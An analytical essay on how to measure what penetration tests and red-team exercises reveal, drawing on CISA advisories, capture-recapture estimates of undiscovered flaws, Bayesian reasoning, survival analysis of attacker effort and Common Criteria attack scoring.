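Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence of how much testers miss in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* They applied four methods of finding vulnerabilities to OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. Exploratory penetration testing, in which people probe the running system as they see fit, found 165 of the 329 more severe flaws that the four methods found in total. Students did much of the work, and professionals might have found more. But the 329 exclude any flaws that all four methods missed, so exploratory testing probably found less than half of the more severe flaws in the system.

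### Estimating what everyone missed

Ecologists use the capture-recapture method to estimate the number of animals they did not catch. They catch n₁ frogs in a pond, mark them and release them. Later they catch n₂ frogs and count the m marked ones. The marked share of the second catch, m/n₂, should be close to the marked share of the whole pond, n₁/N, so the population N is about n₁n₂/m. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, gives an example with catches of 41 and 62 frogs, six of the second catch being marked, which yields about 424. A correction for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, lowers the estimate to 377.

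Geer proposes using the method on software flaws, with three or more independent penetration tests of the same target. In the simplest case, if one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15/10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws, so about five remain. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates, which is more than most organizations hire.

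The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is badly wrong for security. If a system has 20 easy flaws that every team finds and 100 hard ones that each team has a 2 percent chance of finding, two teams will report about 22 flaws each, with 20 in common. The estimate will be 24 flaws when there are 120. The missing flaws are the hard ones, which a well-funded attacker has time to look for. Geer cites work from 1993 by Vander Wiel and Votta, who recommended sorting flaws into groups of similar difficulty and making a separate estimate for each. This works only if reviewers find some of the same flaws in each group, which is unlikely for the hardest group.

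Testers who look for different things cause the opposite error. When Elder and colleagues ran automated scanners over the source code of OpenMRS, the scanners found 823 flaws. Their other three methods found 211 between them, and only one flaw was on both lists. Capture-recapture would give a total of 823 × 211/1, or about 174,000. The overlap is so small because reading code finds different flaws from attacking a running website, so the estimate is almost no guide to how many flaws OpenMRS has.

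The estimate also depends on recognizing when two reports describe the same flaw. If two teams describe one flaw in different words and it is counted as two, the overlap looks too small and the estimate comes out too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in wildlife studies that identify animals by their DNA. Errors in reading the DNA create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again, which inflates the population estimate.

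Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, doubts that there is a total number of vulnerabilities to estimate. Rice's theorem, a result in computing theory, rules out any general procedure for deciding whether a program behaves in a given way. What counts as a vulnerability also depends on the owner's security policy, which can change. Spring concludes that undiscovered vulnerabilities are essentially unlimited in practice. If this is right, capture-recapture can at best estimate how many flaws testers of a certain kind would eventually find.

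Two other methods avoid some of these problems. One is to plant flaws and see how many the testers find. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) mentions this method, and Karger and Schell anticipated it by planting a single trap door in Multics. If testers find seven of ten planted flaws and 14 real ones, the obvious estimate is 14/0.7 = 20 real flaws. But with only ten planted flaws, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 35 to 93 percent, so the total could be anywhere from 15 to 40, even if the planted flaws were as hard to find as the real ones.

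The other method estimates the chance of meeting something new instead of counting what is left. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) divides the number of defects that exactly one user has met by the number of users. On average, the result is slightly higher than the true figure for defects that nobody has met yet. In a simulation with 25 users, the average estimate was 0.293 and the true value 0.277. Suppose ten red teams attack the same unchanged system, and four routes in have each been used by only one team. The estimated chance that an eleventh team gets in by a route nobody has seen is then at most about 4/10. This is closer to what an owner wants to know than a count of flaws, but the method needs several comparable teams and a system that stays the same.

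### When to stop a penetration test

Ecologists can also estimate a population by removing the animals they catch. In Geer's example, one hunt finds 78 frogs and a second hunt of equal length finds 57. If each hunt catches the same fraction of the remaining frogs, the pond started with 78²/(78 − 57), or about 290.

Lardieri, Harrison and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process*, apply similar reasoning to penetration tests at Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer. They complain that most tests continue until the money or time runs out. They suggest counting new findings each week, fitting a curve to the decline and stopping when the team has found 90 percent of the total the curve predicts.

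Lardieri and colleagues' main example is a 26-week test of a major defence system. The team made 153 findings in the first week, fewer in the next two, and more again in weeks four and eight. They fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the first nine weeks of findings. The line correctly predicted that findings would run out in about week 23, while the exponential curve predicted a longer tail. The team had made 80 percent of its findings by week 13 and 90 percent by week 16. The last 134 findings, a tenth of the total, cost ten times as much as the first 134.

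The method requires testers to log their findings and activity every week and to agree on a stopping point with the client. Lardieri and colleagues also recommend teams of 9 to 14 people, and 0.06 weeks of testing per machine for systems with more than 200 machines, or 0.12 weeks per machine for smaller ones. These rules are rough. Under them, a system of 190 machines needs about 23 weeks of testing, while one of 210 needs about 13. The researchers found no statistical relation between team size and the number of findings, and chose the range of 9 to 14 by looking at the data.

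The weekly count depends on effort as well as on how many flaws remain. In a smaller test, findings jumped in week three because the whole team was by then working only on that system. A decline can mean that the testers are tired or out of ideas. The 90 percent is a share of the flaws this team would have found if it had kept testing, so the total excludes flaws the team lacked the skill to find.

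Lardieri and colleagues also rate the statistical power of exploratory testing at 100 percent, reasoning that a route the testers have used is certainly real. Power normally means the chance of detecting something that is there, and by that definition the power of exploratory testing on OpenMRS was about 50 percent at best. Coverage is easier to define for ordinary software settings than for attacks, because no complete list exists of the ideas an attacker might have. In one of Lardieri and colleagues' examples, 256 runs would test every combination of settings, and 64 runs cover every pair.

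The stopping rule is a sensible way to budget a search for faults, but it does not give a limit on p. The findings differ greatly in importance, and Lardieri and colleagues write that teams regularly find critical risks late in a test. In the 26-week example, a team that stopped at 90 percent would have missed 134 findings, and an attacker might need only one of them.

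## What does it tell us that red teams nearly always get in?

Four CISA advisories published since 2023 describe five red-team exercises in detail, and in all five the team took over the organization's Windows domain. If nearly every exercise ends this way, an organization that loses its domain to a red team cannot tell from that result alone whether its security is better or worse than anyone else's. But the exercises differ in what slowed the team down and what the defenders noticed.

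### The first three advisories

CISA (2023) describes a three-month red-team attack in 2022 on a large infrastructure operator that had asked for the test. The team started with no access and sent tailored emails to seven employees. It built rapport with some of them and invited them to a virtual meeting, where a button downloaded malicious code. Two of the seven ran it. A second round of emails, aimed at employees with administrative rights over a particular server, gave the team access to a third workstation and then to the server. The team used the server to make the domain controller, the machine that checks logins for the whole domain, release credentials.

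The team's objective was to get into two specialized servers that the trusted agents had named. It took over workstations connected to both but never got into either server. At one, it was blocked by a request for a second proof of identity. The team ran out of time before it could try to bypass this check or carry out its plan for the other server. CISA describes the operator's security as mature, yet the operator detected nothing, even when the team tried to provoke a response.

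In the SILENTSHIELD exercise, published in July 2024, the red team spent five months inside a federal agency and achieved its goal of taking over the domain. The agency's identity management software blocked common ways of reusing stolen credentials until the team found accounts that the agency had never enrolled in it. According to CISA, the defenders found one of the team's malicious programs and wrote detection rules that caught several similar ones, but the rules missed the team's six other families of tools. The agency's forensics staff also wrote a report on the original break-in but did not recognize how far the team had spread.

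CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes a test of about three months that another infrastructure organization had requested. The team again started from outside, sending phishing emails to 13 employees. One of them ran two malicious files, but a security product the team didn't know about stopped both. The team then found a web shell, a hidden page that lets a visitor run commands on a server, probably left over from earlier outside testing. About two weeks after getting in, the team controlled a domain controller. It then reached several sensitive systems but found no path to the network that held the industrial equipment.

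CISA had meanwhile notified the organization of the hole, and the defenders began hunting for intruders. Over several weeks they reduced the team's access to four machines. The team and the trusted agents then agreed that the defenders would only watch, so that the exercise could continue. A real intruder would not have had this help, but would also not have alerted the defenders by reporting the hole.

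### Two organizations attacked at once

CISA's *A Tale of Two SOCs* (security operations centres), published in August 2026, comes closer to a controlled comparison. CISA attacked two organizations at the same time with similar methods. Organization A belongs to the government services sector, and Organization B runs water and wastewater systems. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that CISA runs these tests only on request.

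At Organization A, a web application still had default passwords on several built-in accounts. The red team used the application to send phishing emails from an internal address and got onto four workstations. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) explains how the team then took control of the domain. Ordinary users could register up to ten computers, and a badly configured certificate service would issue a login certificate in anybody's name. The team registered a computer, requested certificates for privileged accounts and logged in as their owners. It reached three sensitive business systems using passwords stored in plain text and cloud access keys that never expired. It also took over a cloud application that had permission to read staff email, and read the security team's messages to see whether anyone had noticed the attack.

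At Organization B, three employees clicked a malicious link. Each time, the security software raised a medium-severity alert, and staff cut the red team off by isolating the workstation within 2 to 20 minutes. The exercise continued only as an assumed-breach test, in which trusted agents ran the team's program on an ordinary machine to give the team the access it would have had if nobody had caught the intrusion.

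From that machine, the team found the plain-text password of a service account in a configuration file. The account had permission to request a copy of the domain's password data, including the key that signs login tickets, which lets an attacker pose as any user. The team also reached sensitive business systems and, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), every employee's cloud email. It reached a gateway to the network that runs the water equipment but never entered the control systems. The gateway blocked outgoing internet connections, so the team could not control it remotely, and the defenders noticed the activity and isolated the machine.

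Organization A's software detected parts of the attack, but its staff did not recognize them as an attack. This explains why press accounts disagree about whether the organization detected anything. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) says in its title that it did not, and WaterISAC agrees that the organization never noticed. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the security tools raised alerts but the defenders did not respond effectively. CISA's own text, which Starks quotes at length, calls the team's movements "undetected" but also describes low- and medium-severity alerts that reached the operations centre and went unanswered. Thousands of false alarms, some of them rated more severe, "obscured the alerts triggered by red team activity". Analysts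 investigated one genuine alert, but they could not find out who owned the server and dismissed the alert as false.

IntelFusions slightly overstates the similarity when it describes the two operations centres as under identical pressure. Organization A's employees received phishing emails from an internal address, which people tend to trust. Organization A also had several operations centres that could not see each other's alerts. CISA plausibly attributes the different outcomes to people and processes, but two organizations are too few to separate the possible causes.

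### How little a near-certain success shows

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all organizations have strong security and half have weak, and that a skilled team gets into 99 percent of the weak ones and 90 percent of the strong ones. By Bayes' theorem, a test result multiplies the odds that an organization is weak by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that result at a weak organization divided by its chance at a strong one.

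A success is 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 times as likely at a weak organization as at a strong one. It moves even odds to 1.1 to 1, which raises the probability that the organization is weak from 50 to 52 percent. A failure has a 1 percent chance at a weak organization and a 10 percent chance at a strong one, so it multiplies the odds of "strong" by ten and raises the probability that the organization is strong from 50 to 91 percent. It would take 25 independent successes in a row to bring the odds of "weak" from even to ten to one.

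Information theory expresses the same point in bits. If a test succeeds with probability q, its outcome provides on average

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits of information. A fair coin toss provides one bit. A test with a 95 percent chance of success provides about 0.29 bits on average, and a success provides only 0.07, because everyone expected it.

Even 0.29 bits overstates what the client learns about its security, because luck also affects the outcome. In the example with strong and weak organizations, the overall success rate is 94.5 percent and the outcome provides 0.31 bits. But someone who already knew whether the organization was strong or weak would still have an average of 0.27 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The client therefore learns only the difference, about 0.03 bits, about which type it is, and it would need one bit to be certain.

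A test is more informative when strong and weak organizations have very different chances of withstanding it. The client can influence that difference by choosing the objective, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Objective | Success against weak | Success against strong | Probability of "weak" after a success | Probability of "strong" after a failure | Information about the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
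| Easy | 99% | 90% | 52% | 91% | 0.03 bits |
| Harder | 90% | 40% | 69% | 86% | 0.21 bits |
| Nearly impossible | 10% | 1% | 91% | 52% | 0.03 bits |

The harder objective provides more than six times as much information as the easy one. The nearly impossible objective is as uninformative as the easy one because its result is just as predictable.

The red team in the 2022 exercise succeeded if its objective was the domain, but not if it was the two servers that the trusted agents had named. "Red teams nearly always get in" is a claim about reaching the domain, so a company whose most valuable files sit behind further barriers should set those files as the objective. For example, an AI laboratory could ask a team to copy its model weights instead of taking over its office network.

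The failure in 2022 is weaker evidence of protection because the team still had ideas to try at the deadline. CISA judged the plan for one server "seemingly viable", and the team had potential ways around the block at the other. Many weak organizations might also have held out that long. If 60 percent of strong organizations and 40 percent of weak ones would have done so, the failure multiplies the odds that the organization is strong by only 1.5.

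### What a success is still good for

A red team's success proves that a path exists, and the path is often much harder to predict than the outcome. The organization in the November 2024 advisory knew it was running outdated software on a web server, and its management had accepted the risk, but its defenders did not know about the web shell on the same server. The exercise revealed the web shell, and the defenders could then remove it, even if everyone had been sure the team would get in.

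Some findings are also predictable. In all five exercises, the team found passwords in plain text, in scripts, a former employee's list or configuration files. IntelFusions reports that CISA's team has never seen an organization apply Microsoft's conditional access rules to cloud applications, which would have blocked the theft of email at Organization A. These weaknesses are worth fixing, and an organization can look for them without hiring anyone to attack it. But finding a weakness that every organization shares doesn't help distinguish strong organizations from weak ones.

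A success also disproves any claim that the defences stop every attack of that kind. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that they stop most of them, since defences that stop 90 percent of attacks will still let in one team in ten.

### Volunteers and published cases

If the five published exercises were a random sample of independent trials, five successes would imply, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of taking a domain is at least 55 percent. If success instead means gaining a lasting foothold from outside, Organization B counts as a failure for the red team, and with four successes in five trials the lower limit falls to 34 percent. Counting it as a failure may overstate its defenders' success, because the team in the November 2024 advisory also failed at phishing and then found another way in.

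The sample is not random, however. Four of the five organizations asked for the test, and CISA could have attacked the fifth, the federal agency, without permission. Organizations that volunteer may take security more seriously than most, or they may already suspect that something is wrong, so it is unclear whether they are better or worse protected than the rest.

CISA also chooses which exercises to publish, and Starks notes that such advisories have been rare. CISA prepared at least the first three in coordination with the organizations it had attacked, so an organization's willingness to cooperate may affect which cases appear. An exercise in which the team made no progress would also give other defenders fewer weaknesses to learn about. If CISA published only exercises in which its team took control of the domain, the public would see five successes out of five whether the true rate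 was 30 percent or 99 percent. The likelihood ratio between those rates would be 1, so we could learn nothing about the true rate from the published record.

CISA's yearly statistics are a better source for how often its teams succeed, but *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* reports that gaining access to Active Directory, the Windows system that manages a domain's accounts, is "not unusual" in most of CISA's exercises. It adds that CISA rarely finds defenders who can secure and monitor Active Directory quickly and effectively. If so, a good response is more informative than a break-in, because few organizations respond well.

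### Stages and detections as outcomes

Recording the result of each stage shows differences that a single pass or fail hides. The table does this for the five exercises, with a dash where CISA reported no attempt.

| Stage | Infrastructure operator (2023 advisory) | Federal agency (July 2024) | Infrastructure organization (November 2024) | Organization A (2026) | Organization B (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
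| Lasting foothold from outside | Yes | Yes | Yes, after phishing failed | Yes | No |
| Windows domain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a supplied foothold |
| Sensitive systems | Neither of two | Yes | Some | Three | Yes |
| Industrial equipment | – | – | No | – | No |
| Staff cut off some of the team's access | No | No | Yes, after CISA's warning | No | Yes |

Organizations A and B differ in every row except the one for the domain. To see how much another row can add, suppose that strong organizations isolate the first compromised workstation 60 percent of the time and weak ones 5 percent of the time. Isolation then multiplies the odds of "strong" by 12, and its absence multiplies them by about 0.42. Starting from even odds, the probability of strong security rises to 92 percent for Organization B and falls to 30 percent for Organization A. If the client had recorded only the loss of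 the domain, the probability would be 48 percent for both. On these figures, recording whether the workstation was isolated provides 0.28 bits of information about the type of organization, almost nine times as much as recording a near-certain success.

"Strong" in this calculation really means strong at catching intruders early. eWeek points out that Organization B's fast response did not show that its accounts and cloud permissions were equally secure, and they were not. It is therefore better to estimate each stage separately:

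P(target) = P(foothold) × P(domain, given a foothold) × P(target, given the domain)

The assumed-breach half of the test at Organization B is evidence about only the last two factors. The first factor depends on how often attackers try. If the staff isolate 90 percent of compromised workstations before the attacker moves on, and the cases are independent, an attacker who compromises three workstations has a 27 percent chance of keeping at least one. The staff isolated all three workstations in the test, but three cases are too few to establish even a 90 percent rate, and they probably weren't independent. All three involved the same phishing campaign, and an attacker whose program did not trigger the alert might have kept all three machines.

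Testers can also stage events to measure detection. In the November 2024 exercise, the team staged 13 late in the test, and the advisory describes 12 of them. Staff acted on four. After spotting a tool that maps the network, they blocked a domain that the team used for remote control. They also blocked suspicious traffic from a workstation, and removed the team's access to a machine hours after it sent out a gigabyte of mock data. When two of the nine users affected by simulated ransomware reported it, staff traced every machine that had run it. Automatic controls countered three more events, for instance by deleting a well-known malicious file. The other five met no effective response at first, including a direct connection from a domain controller to an outside machine, which should never happen.

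One of those five was the creation of new accounts with full control of the domain. The organization had an alert for this, but it was switched off. After the organization switched it on, the team repeated the event and the alert worked. A pass-fail result for the whole exercise would not have shown the fault or the repair.

These 12 events are more useful for comparing organizations that face the same list, or one organization from year to year, than for calculating a detection rate, because some are much easier to notice than others. The comparison also requires records from both the red team and the defenders. CISA acknowledges that its team could not fully see how the organization responded and had no neutral group to help assess the responses. At Organization A, the team learned about the unanswered alerts by reading the defenders' email.

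## Can time and effort grade what pass or fail cannot?

Suppose five red teams attack Company A, five attack Company B, and all ten succeed. The companies' pass-fail records are identical. But if the teams needed 10 weeks in total at A and 100 at B, B is harder to break into, at least for teams like these. The Pentagon has likewise reported that its red teams needed more time. Time and effort are also natural measures for comparing a test with RAND's classes of attacker, which differ in how many people they can assign to an attack and for how long.

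### What to count

Calendar time alone is a poor measure of resistance, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) propose measuring effort instead, which includes the attacker's money, time, experience and ability. Effort also covers study away from the target and attacks that take almost no time, such as offering a bribe, whose chance of success depends partly on its size.

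On this view, a system's security is its probability of holding out against a given expenditure of effort.

| Measure | What distorts it | Comparable across exercises? |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Holidays, approvals, waiting for someone to open an email | Only for similar teams and schedules |
| Tester hours | Differences in skill, programs that run overnight | Fairly well, if every team logs the same activities |
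| Money | Tools the team already owned | Well for purchases, less well for salaries |
| Skill | Ability that qualifications do not show | Only in broad grades |
| Tools consumed | The work of building them | As a list, separating public tools from private ones |
| Help given | Nobody knows how the team would have done without it | Only between exercises with the same help |

Calendar time, machine time and tester hours can differ greatly for the same attack. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a student experiment in which a password-guessing program ran for about 24 hours on 22 workstations and revealed seven passwords. The run took about one calendar day and 528 machine-hours, but little of the attacker's own time. Tester hours are probably the best single measure for most exercises, if the record also lists the team's skills,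 its tools and any help it received.

### Hazards and unfinished exercises

Some teams never reach the objective, so an average of the recorded times leaves out the hardest cases. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, can include them.

Suppose five teams separately attack the same unchanged system. Three succeed after 3, 8 and 15 weeks, and two stop without success after 20 weeks. The last two results are censored, since they show only that those teams needed more than 20 weeks. Averaging the three successes gives 8.7 weeks, which is too low. Counting the other two teams as if they had succeeded at week 20 gives 13.2 weeks, which is still too low.

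The hazard is the rate at which teams succeed among those still trying. If T is the time a team needs, S(t) is the probability that T is longer than t, and f(t) is the probability density of T, the hazard is:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

In the simplest case the hazard is a constant h, so a team in its tenth week is as likely to succeed in the next hour as a team that has just started. The chance of holding out for t weeks is then exp(−ht), by the same argument that gave the chance of a year without a breach. The best estimate of h is the number of successes divided by the total time all the teams spent trying:

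h = 3 / (3 + 8 + 15 + 20 + 20) = 3/66, or about 0.045 per week

The median time is ln(2)/h, or about 15 weeks. The chance that a team succeeds within 12 weeks is 1 − exp(−12 × 3/66), or about 42 percent.

The Kaplan-Meier curve estimates the chance that a defense holds out past a given time, and it requires no assumption about the shape of the hazard. Each time a team succeeds, the analyst multiplies the previous estimate by the fraction of teams still trying just before that moment that did not succeed at it.

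| Week of success | Teams still trying | Share that did not succeed | Estimated chance of holding out longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 8 | 4 | 3/4 | 60% |
| 15 | 3 | 2/3 | 40% |

The curve stays flat between successes. It ends at week 20 because no team tried for longer. On this curve, the chance of success within 12 weeks is 40 percent, close to the 42 percent estimated by assuming a constant hazard.

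The method is more useful when teams stop at different times. If one of the unsuccessful teams had stopped at week 10, only two teams would still have been trying in week 15. The last factor would be 1/2 instead of 2/3, and the estimated chance of holding out beyond week 15 would be 30 percent.

### How precise the estimates are

Three successes are too few to estimate the hazard precisely. If we treat the 66 weeks as fixed, the exact 95 percent interval for the expected number of successes is 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing by 66 gives a hazard between 0.009 and 0.133 per week. The median time to success could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 74 weeks, and the chance of success within 12 weeks anywhere from 11 to 80 percent.

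Recording the times adds little precision in this example. The pass-fail record alone, three successes in five trials, puts the chance of success within 20 weeks between 15 and 95 percent. Adding the times and assuming a constant hazard narrows that range only to 17 to 93 percent. The precision depends mainly on the number of successes, which is the same in both cases.

Times are much more useful when every team succeeds. All five exercises succeeded at each of Companies A and B, in 10 weeks at A and 100 weeks at B, so the estimated hazard is ten times as high at A. The 95 percent interval for that ratio is 2.7 to 37, so ten exercises are enough to show that B is more resistant, if the hazards are constant and the teams are comparable.

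When no team succeeds, recording times gives no more information than pass-fail results about the chance of success within the period tested. Five exercises of 20 weeks each without a success give 100 weeks of trying and an upper limit on the hazard of about 3/100 per week. The upper limit on the chance of success within 20 weeks is then 45 percent, the same as for five pass-fail trials without a success. If the hazard is constant, the analyst can also calculate limits for other periods, such as 30 percent for 12 weeks.

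### If the hazard is not constant

An attacker may become more likely to succeed as the work goes on. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of someone who guesses passwords at random and never repeats one. With 1,000 possible passwords, the first guess has one chance in 1,000 of being right, but after 900 failures the next has one in 100. The list of failed guesses is therefore valuable, and the attacker could even sell it. The chance of success can also fall over time, since attackers abandon a method once its possibilities seem exhausted.

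A group's average hazard can fall even when no individual system's hazard changes. Suppose half the systems in a group have a hazard of 0.2 per week and the other half have 0.01, so the average starts at 0.105. After ten weeks, attackers have broken into most of the weak systems, and the average among the rest is about 0.035. The group seems to be getting more secure only because most of the weak systems have dropped out.

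This table shows three kinds of hazard fitted to the same five results. The falling hazard is proportional to 1/√t and the rising one to t.

| Hazard | Success within 1 week | Within 12 weeks | Within 52 weeks | Within 12 more weeks, after 20 without success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 16% | 45% | 71% | 19% |
| Constant | 4% | 42% | 91% | 42% |
| Rising | 0.3% | 33% | 99.9% | 82% |

The estimates for 12 weeks are fairly close because that period lies within the range of the data. The estimates for other periods differ greatly, and five results are too few to show which is right. The constant hazard fits best, but the results are less than three times as likely under it as under either alternative.

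Using a short test to estimate protection against a longer attack requires extrapolation. Two testers working for six weeks spend 12 person-weeks. An OC3 attack, as RAND defines it, involves ten people working for several months, or about 170 person-weeks if "several" means four. Estimating protection against OC3 from such a test would therefore mean extrapolating to about fourteen times the effort observed in the test.

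### Students against a live Unix network

The best-known experiments on attacker effort took place at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. In the pilot, Olovsson and colleagues invited final-year computer engineering students to attack a network of 22 Unix workstations and a file server while other people kept using it. The students had ordinary accounts and physical access to the workstations but not to the server. Thirteen took part over seven weeks in early 1993 and submitted 37 reports of attacks and 25 of breaches, almost half of them in the first few days.

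About two thirds of the methods were standard ones that the students seemed to know already. Nine students tried to restart a workstation in a maintenance mode that would give them full control of it, and all nine succeeded. Seven then used this control to take over the server. Six ran password-guessing programs, and four reported success. The administrator hardly noticed the experiment, although he had to change back a master password that a student had altered.

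The researchers wanted to combine time, skill and resources into one measure of effort, but found no way to. Some students logged only their time at the keyboard and left out planning. Others worked on several attacks at once and could not divide their hours between them. One student had to look up the maintenance mode in manuals and took much longer than most of the others, who simply tried it. The students also disagreed about what counted as a breach.

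Jonsson and Olovsson (1996) hypothesized from this and similar experiments, in *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process*, that attackers go through three phases. In the first, a learning phase, they know too little to succeed except by luck. They then enter a standard attack phase, where they try known methods and succeed much more often. Finally, in an innovative phase, they have used up the known methods and must invent new ones, so their success rate drops again. The hazard would therefore rise and then fall.

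Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, found that the times between breaches in the standard phase appeared to follow an exponential distribution, as they would under a constant hazard. This supports the simple formula for attackers working through known methods against a modestly protected system. It gives much less support for applying the formula to an attack on a well-defended laboratory, where most known methods should fail and the attacker would soon reach the innovative phase.

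### Modelled and observed times

Experiments with live attackers are expensive, so some researchers calculate the time instead. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2006), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, built a model at Idaho National Laboratory to estimate how much a set of repairs had improved an industrial control system. The model covers three situations:

- The attacker already has a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, for one of the component's known flaws. The break-in takes one day on average.
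- The component has known flaws, but the attacker must find or write an exploit. Each try takes 5.8 days on average.
- No known flaw is usable, so the attacker must wait for a new one or discover it. An expert needs about 21 days and a novice about 193.

The expected time is the average of these three, weighted by the probability of each. An expert has more exploits available than a novice and can use a larger share of the flaws, so the weights depend on both skill and the number of flaws.

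The repairs cut the number of serious flaws that a scanner found across the system by 86 percent, from 154 to 21, but the weakest component still had 11 of its original 19. The estimated time to break into it rose only from 2.9 to 3.8 days for an expert and from 55.5 to 79.1 days for a novice. Both increases were under 50 percent, much smaller than the nineteenfold difference between expert and novice before the repairs.

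McQueen and colleagues acknowledge that they had not validated these estimates. They chose one working day for a ready-made exploit "somewhat arbitrarily", after weighing a practitioner's remark about "a few days" against Jonsson's experiments, in which two amateurs took about four hours. They were not sure whether this meant four hours in total or four hours each. One expert on the team judged a sample of 20 flaws to estimate which ones attackers at each skill level could use. The results are therefore mainly useful for comparing repairs under the same assumptions. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* later addressed mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the model, and Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt (2023) describe updated parameters for industrial systems and an extension from single components to whole networks.

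Holm (2014), in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, analysed intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years and tested whether the times to the first intrusion and between intrusions followed an exponential distribution. A log-normal distribution fitted the times between intrusions better, and a Pareto distribution fitted the time to the first one better. Very long times are more common under both than under an exponential distribution with the same typical values. Computers that had already suffered intrusions also tended to suffer the next one sooner.

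Holm's result is compatible with Jonsson and Olovsson's because the two studies measured different things. The students were attacking throughout the time they logged, while nobody was attacking Holm's computers for much of the time. His computers also differed in how their owners used and protected them. If each computer has a constant hazard but the hazards differ between computers, the pooled data show the same excess of long times. Under one common assumption about how the hazards vary, the times follow a Pareto distribution exactly. An organization that pools exercises from many different targets should expect a similar pattern.

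### Work factor and delay

Around 2000, the US defence research agency DARPA paid for red-team experiments that treated the attacker's effort as a result. In a paper that Bellevue University dates to 2001, Schudel and Wood hypothesised that the "adversary work factor", the effort an attacker needs, can be measured and reveals the relative strengths of complex systems. Bellevue University compares this to safe ratings, which state how long a safe must withstand a burglary attempt. Abstracts on Sciweavers, an index of research papers, describe over a dozen DARPA laboratory experiments with live red teams and a programme of tests on defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection. Kewley and Lowry, who worked on these experiments, studied how such layers changed the attackers' behaviour.

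Layers add to an attacker's time only if the attacker has to get through each of them. If one barrier takes four weeks and the next takes six, an attacker who must pass both needs ten weeks. But if phishing gets around the four-week barrier in a day, that barrier hardly delays anyone who thinks of phishing.

Delay is most valuable when it gives somebody time to respond. Suppose the attacker has a constant hazard h of reaching the objective, and the defenders have a constant rate d of finding and removing the attacker. The attacker gets there first with probability:

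h / (h + d)

If h is 3/66 per week and defenders take four weeks on average (d = 1/4), the attacker wins about 15 percent of the time. If the defenders are as slow as the attacker, averaging 22 weeks, they still stop half of the attacks. In *Defense in Depth*, Lohn (2019) developed a more general theory of blocking and delaying attackers and likewise found that defenders do not always need to act as quickly as attackers. He also found that the number of defences required grows more slowly than the number of attackers.

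To use the formula, an organization also has to measure the defenders' times. Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact* (2026) describes how the software company's red team records the time to detect an attack, to stop it from going further and to remove it completely. The detection clock starts when the testers take an action that should trigger an alert and stops when an alert reaches incident responders. Adobe gives two starting points for the removal clock, the first alert and the moment the attacker installs a lasting foothold. In an intrusion as long as CISA's at the federal agency, the choice could change the result by months.

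### Scoring attacks under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, combines several kinds of effort into one grade. An evaluator looks for ways to attack a product and gives each one points for what an attacker would need to carry it out. These are the main point values in version 3.1 of the standard's evaluation methodology.

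| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 4 for up to a month, 10 for up to three months, 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient attacker, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Access to the product | 0 for unlimited, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
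| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for custom-made, 9 for several custom-made kinds |

The total is the attack potential required. A total below 10 is "basic", 10 to 13 is "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 is "moderate", 20 to 24 is "high", and 25 or more is "beyond high". If the easiest attack that works takes a month (4 points) and requires an expert (6), restricted documents (3), moderate access (4) and specialised equipment (4), its total is 21. The product then resists attackers with moderate potential but not those with high potential.

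This scoring system suits smartcards well. Cards of one model are nearly identical, so a laboratory can destroy dozens of them and apply what it learns to millions of others. The system being tested ends at the edge of the chip. A small group of specialised laboratories and manufacturers in Europe keeps a shared catalogue of attacks and agrees on how to score them. Their rules for smartcards score the work of devising an attack separately from that of repeating it on another card.

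Whole organizations are much harder to score. An organization has no second copy to test, its staff and software change every week, and its defenders may react during the attack. A phishing email that works on one employee in fifty has no single score for time or access. The points are also set by convention, so a score of 20 does not mean an attack is twice as hard as one worth 10, and the score does not give a probability of success. The score reflects the easiest attack the evaluators found, so an easier one they missed would lower the grade.

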